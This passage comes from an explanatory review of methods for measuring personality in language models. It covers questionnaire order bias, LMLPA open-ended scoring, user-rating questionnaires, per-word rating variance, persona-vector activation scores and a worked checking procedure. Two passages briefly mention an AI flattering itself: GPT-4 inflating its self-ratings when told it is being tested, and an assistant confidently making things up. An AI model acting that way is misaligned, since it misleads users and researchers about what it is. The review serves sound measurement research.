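With $r = 0.3$ and $w = 0.5$, this cautious model chooses the riskier option 65 per cent of the time if that option is always labelled B, 15 per cent if it is always labelled A, and 40 per cent if it has each label equally often. Meyer and colleagues found that the average size of the bias was 0.51 on their risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality test, and concluded that using behavioural tasks does not avoid the problem.

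Even when the order of the options is balanced, it can be confounded with another feature of the task. In one of the lottery tasks, the risky option has one position for gains and the other for losses, so a model that gambles only to avoid losses could look like one that prefers a particular label. To distinguish the two, researchers need to vary the risky option's position separately within gains and within losses.

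### Judging what a model writes

Zheng and colleagues tried to remove the option list with LMLPA, a set of open-ended questions based on the Big Five Inventory. They reworded the inventory's 44 items to be about language and revised them with five psychology experts. The item about being "depressed, blue" became "To what extent do you generate text expressing sadness, hopelessness, or low energy?" The model replies in one sentence that includes "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never" and gives a reason. A second model converts the sentence into a score.

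The prompt still lists the five frequency words, so the researchers reversed their order to test whether it affected the answers. GPT-4-Turbo chose a different word on eight of the 44 questions. One of those changes, from never writing disrespectfully to always writing respectfully, kept the same meaning, so the researchers corrected it by hand. After that correction, weighted kappa was 0.730, compared with 0.401 for the ordinary inventory.

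The comparison favours LMLPA because the ordinary inventory was put through a harder change. Reversing the inventory's options also swapped which number meant agreement, whereas "never" meant the same thing in both versions of LMLPA. LMLPA's 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.554 to 0.905, also overlaps with the inventory's. Open-ended answers are probably more stable, but this experiment can't show by how much.

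LMLPA is also still a self-report. The judge rates how the model describes itself, such as its claim that it is never disrespectful, rather than how it replies to a rude user. The prompt also opens by announcing a personality test, and Salecha and colleagues found that such an announcement made GPT-4's self-ratings more flattering. A researcher could avoid both problems by giving the judge the model's ordinary replies instead.

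A model used as a judge has its own biases. BART, an older model used as a rater in the study, evaluates each possible rating separately instead of choosing from a list. GPT-4-Turbo, another rater, does choose from a list, so order effects could return at that stage. Model judges may also give high ratings to a manner that people don't value, as the gap between human and model ratings in Contreras's study suggests.

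### Ratings by users

People can also rate the system after using it. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) defines a machine's personality by its behaviour and the impression this makes on users. The model began with seven dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, humour, honesty, artificiality and serviceability. It leaves out neuroticism and openness, which experts in an earlier study had considered less relevant to designing conversational agents.

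Dregger and colleagues wrote a questionnaire for these dimensions and tested it in three experiments with a total of 395 participants, using a mock-up and two working systems based on language models. Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over from human psychology. Extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension, but some dimensions specific to machines did. In the third experiment, the BFI-2 had poor reliability and its factors made no sense. The new questionnaire did better, though the researchers call the evidence initial.

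Changing a system's personality significantly affected users' satisfaction, their intention to keep using it, and their sense of social presence. User ratings therefore suit a designer who wants to know how an assistant comes across. They also avoid any position bias in the model, because users fill in the questionnaire.

User ratings are weaker evidence about the model itself. With many raters and only a few systems, much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between people, so the factors may describe how users perceive machines more than how machines differ. Users' impressions can also be wrong. For example, a user who cannot check an assistant's facts may rate it as honest when it confidently makes things up.

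Dregger and colleagues also argue that dimensions discovered in machines may be familiar traits under new names, an objection that applies to their own model too. For example, a researcher should check how strongly "serviceability" correlates with agreeableness before treating it as a new trait.

### Many ratings and a statistical model of bias

Kriegmair and Wulff started from the opposite end. Instead of adapting a personality test, they had ten open models rate 107,083 words on scales such as how exciting, concrete, funny or masculine each word is. Every model rated each word five times per scale, for a total of about 74.9 million ratings across 14 scales. For word $i$, model $j$ and repetition $k$, they split the rating into

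$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_i$ is the word's effect shared across models, $\beta_j$ is the model's tendency to give high or low ratings, $\iota_{ij}$ is that model's particular reaction to that word, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is noise. Suppose the average excitement rating is 5 and models generally rate "spider" 1.5 points higher. One model's ratings are generally 0.4 points above average, but it consistently rates "spider" 0.9 points lower than these effects predict. Its typical rating for "spider" is 5 + 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 6.0. Each model must rate each word more than once, because otherwise a consistent reaction would look the same as noise.

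Particular reactions accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for how positive a word is to 34.0 per cent for its association with gender. Simulations without such reactions never produced more than 0.033 per cent. A model's peculiarities on 13 of the scales also predicted its own peculiarities on the remaining scale 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' peculiarities did. Kriegmair and Wulff call this pattern "machine individuality".

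The equation removes a general shift up or down, but not every response style. If a model uses the ends of the scale more than other models do, it stretches each word's distance from the average by some factor $c_j$, and the extra $(c_j - 1)\tau_i$ ends up in $\iota_{ij}$. Shared judgements account for 32.1 per cent of the variance, so explaining all of the individuality (16.9 per cent) this way would require stretch factors with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{16.9/32.1} \approx 0.73$. That is implausibly large, but a standard deviation of 0.3 would still account for about 3 percentage points. Each scale except positivity, which combined two prompts, also had only one basic prompt and one direction, so some of the individuality may be a reaction to the format.

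The study gives the best evidence so far that models differ in stable ways, but a reaction to a word such as "spider" is not a personality trait. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these reactions persist in longer contexts or predict behaviour.

### Traits read from internal activations

A researcher with access to a model's internal activations can try to measure a trait without relying on the answers the model chooses. The usual tool is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To compute one, the researcher prompts the model to express a trait and then its opposite, and subtracts the average activations in the second condition from those in the first. The result is a direction in the model's activation space. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the position of the activations along this direction at the end of a prompt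 predicts how strongly the reply will express the trait.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, turned persona vectors into a score. They collect average activations under trait-promoting, trait-avoiding and neutral prompts, $\bar h_{+}$, $\bar h_{-}$ and $\bar h_0$. They then calculate how far along the line from $\bar h_{-}$ to $\bar h_{+}$ the neutral activations lie:

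$$c = \frac{(\bar h_0 - \bar h_{-})\cdot(\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-})}{\lVert \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{score} = s_{-} + c\,(s_{+} - s_{-})$$

The anchors $s_{+}$ and $s_{-}$ are a judge model's ratings, from 0 to 100, of the text written under the two opposed prompts. If the anchors are 95 and 15 and the neutral activations lie 60 per cent of the way from the low end to the high end, the score is 63.

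The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, with the standard deviation across ten versions of each test.

| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged free text | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.5 ± 6.4 | 87.5 ± 3.7 | 82.5 ± 1.1 | 83.6 ± 0.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 60.0 ± 7.2 | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 90.5 ± 2.5 | 87.6 ± 0.7 |
| Extraversion | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
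| Agreeableness | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |

The activation scores vary least, but the versions weren't equivalent across methods. Ma and colleagues reworded the items for the questionnaires, but used different questions about the same trait for the other two methods. The model's extraversion scores from the four methods also differ by up to 24 points, and stability alone can't show which one is right. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors still depend on a judge, and that the formula assumes a model's neutral behaviour lies on a straight line between two performances. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only the developer can apply the activation method to a model with private weights.

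Activation measures can also inherit the faults of questionnaires. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B complete a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then learned directions that predicted the scores from the model's activations. The directions cleanly separated adjectives for high and low levels of each trait, so they captured more than the questionnaire items. But the scores they were trained to predict came from the model's own questionnaire answers. *Your LLM, Your Style* notes that other activation studies also usually derive their directions from questionnaire prompts, trait descriptions or the last tokens of replies.

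To see whether the directions influenced the output, Frising and Balcells pushed the model's activations along the extraversion direction. The model then picked more extraverted statements from a list of ten. The effect vanished when the prompt described a character, and free replies hardly changed. A direction can therefore control how a model chooses from a fixed list without much affecting what it writes elsewhere.

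### A minimum procedure for questionnaires

Questionnaires are inexpensive to run and work on private models, so researchers will keep using them. The seven checks below are the minimum needed to make a score interpretable. Researchers should randomly sample several answers to each item, because the single most probable answer doesn't show how close the choice was.

1. Delete the statement and record how the model rates the blank. If the real statements draw the same ratings, stop there.
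2. Give every item with agreement listed first and again with agreement listed last, and score by the option's words. Report how many answers change, next to how many change on a plain repetition. Add one order that moves the middle option.
3. Repeat the test with letters, with numbers and without labels. Dividing out a label's prior probability is a cheaper but weaker substitute.
4. Use as many reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed ones, and report the agreement bias beside the trait score.
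5. Write several equivalent versions of the instructions before seeing any scores, and report the results for all of them.
6. Present each item in a fresh conversation and again after a long ordinary one, using a separate copy of the long conversation for each item. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that a model's default persona can drift in some natural conversations.
7. Before collecting any scores, write down which behaviour the score should predict and what result would count as failure. Observe that behaviour in conversations that don't contain the questionnaire.

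### The procedure applied to one model

Suppose a company wants an agreeable assistant for customer service and gives a candidate model twenty agreeableness items. Agreeing with an item indicates high agreeableness for ten of them and low agreeableness for the other ten. The table shows this hypothetical model's average raw ratings on a five-point scale.

| Items | Agreement listed first | Agreement listed last |
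|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Reverse-keyed | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Blank | 3.5 | 3.1 |

Adding a position effect $p$ to the earlier response equation separates three influences. Leaving out noise, a rating is

$$x = 3 + k(\theta - 3) + b + dp$$

where $k$ is the item's key, $\theta$ the trait, $b$ the bias towards agreement wherever it appears, and $d$ is +1 when agreement comes first and −1 when it comes last. Half the difference between the columns gives $p = 0.2$. The average of the four ratings of real items is 3.3, so $b = 0.3$. The forward-keyed items average 4.4 and the reverse-keyed ones 2.2, so $\theta = 3 + (4.4 - 2.2)/2 = 4.1$. The blank ratings match the two biases exactly here, but a real model might refuse to rate a blank or choose the midpoint.

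| Check | Result | Claim it allows | Claim it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank item | Blank averages 3.3; real items average 4.4 and 2.2 | The statements affect the ratings | None |
| Both orders | 42% of answers change, against 10% on repetition | The average over both orders is usable with caution | One order is enough |
| Labels | Trait estimate stays between 4.0 and 4.2 | The labels hardly matter | None |
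| Balanced keys | Trait 4.1, bias +0.3 | The model rates itself as agreeable | Its agreeableness is 4.6 |
| Ten equivalent prompts | Standard deviation 0.25; a rival model averages 4.0 with the same spread | The rating is above the midpoint under all ten | It is more agreeable than the rival |
| Continued conversation | 3.4 after thirty turns of complaints | It rates itself as agreeable at the start of a conversation | The rating is stable |
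| Behaviour | People judge 62% of 200 replies to rude customers courteous; the company required 80% | None | It will treat customers kindly |

The difference of 0.1 between the model and its rival is too small to separate them. Each model's average over ten prompts has a standard error of about 0.08, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.11. The checks don't support a comparison with people either, which would require measurement invariance. The estimate of 4.1 may include self-flattery, which balanced keys don't remove, so the table reports only that the model "rates itself" as agreeable.

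Giving every item in both orders doubles the number of prompts. Meyer and colleagues' untested proposal to reverse the scale on only half of the items would avoid the doubling. On this test, five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items would list agreement first, and the other ten would list it last. The same formulas would apply only if the two halves were equally easy to agree with. A single item rated 2 points lower because of its content would lower its half's average by 0.2 and shift the estimate of $p$ by 0.1, half of the real effect. Assigning the items at random and repeating the test with several assignments would reduce this risk.

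For this model, half-reversal would only partly replace reverse-keyed items, although Meyer and colleagues hope it could spare researchers from writing them. With forward-keyed items alone, half-reversal would cancel the position effect and give a score of (4.6 + 4.2)/2 = 4.4, which still includes the 0.3 points of agreement bias.

Even if the model had passed the behavioural check, the result would not have shown that the questionnaire predicts courtesy. If people had judged 90 per cent of the replies courteous, the company could have relied on the replies and ignored the questionnaire. To test whether the questionnaire predicts courtesy, a researcher would have to give both tests to many models. As a rough guide, Contreras estimates that a correlation of 0.40 would require about 50 models.
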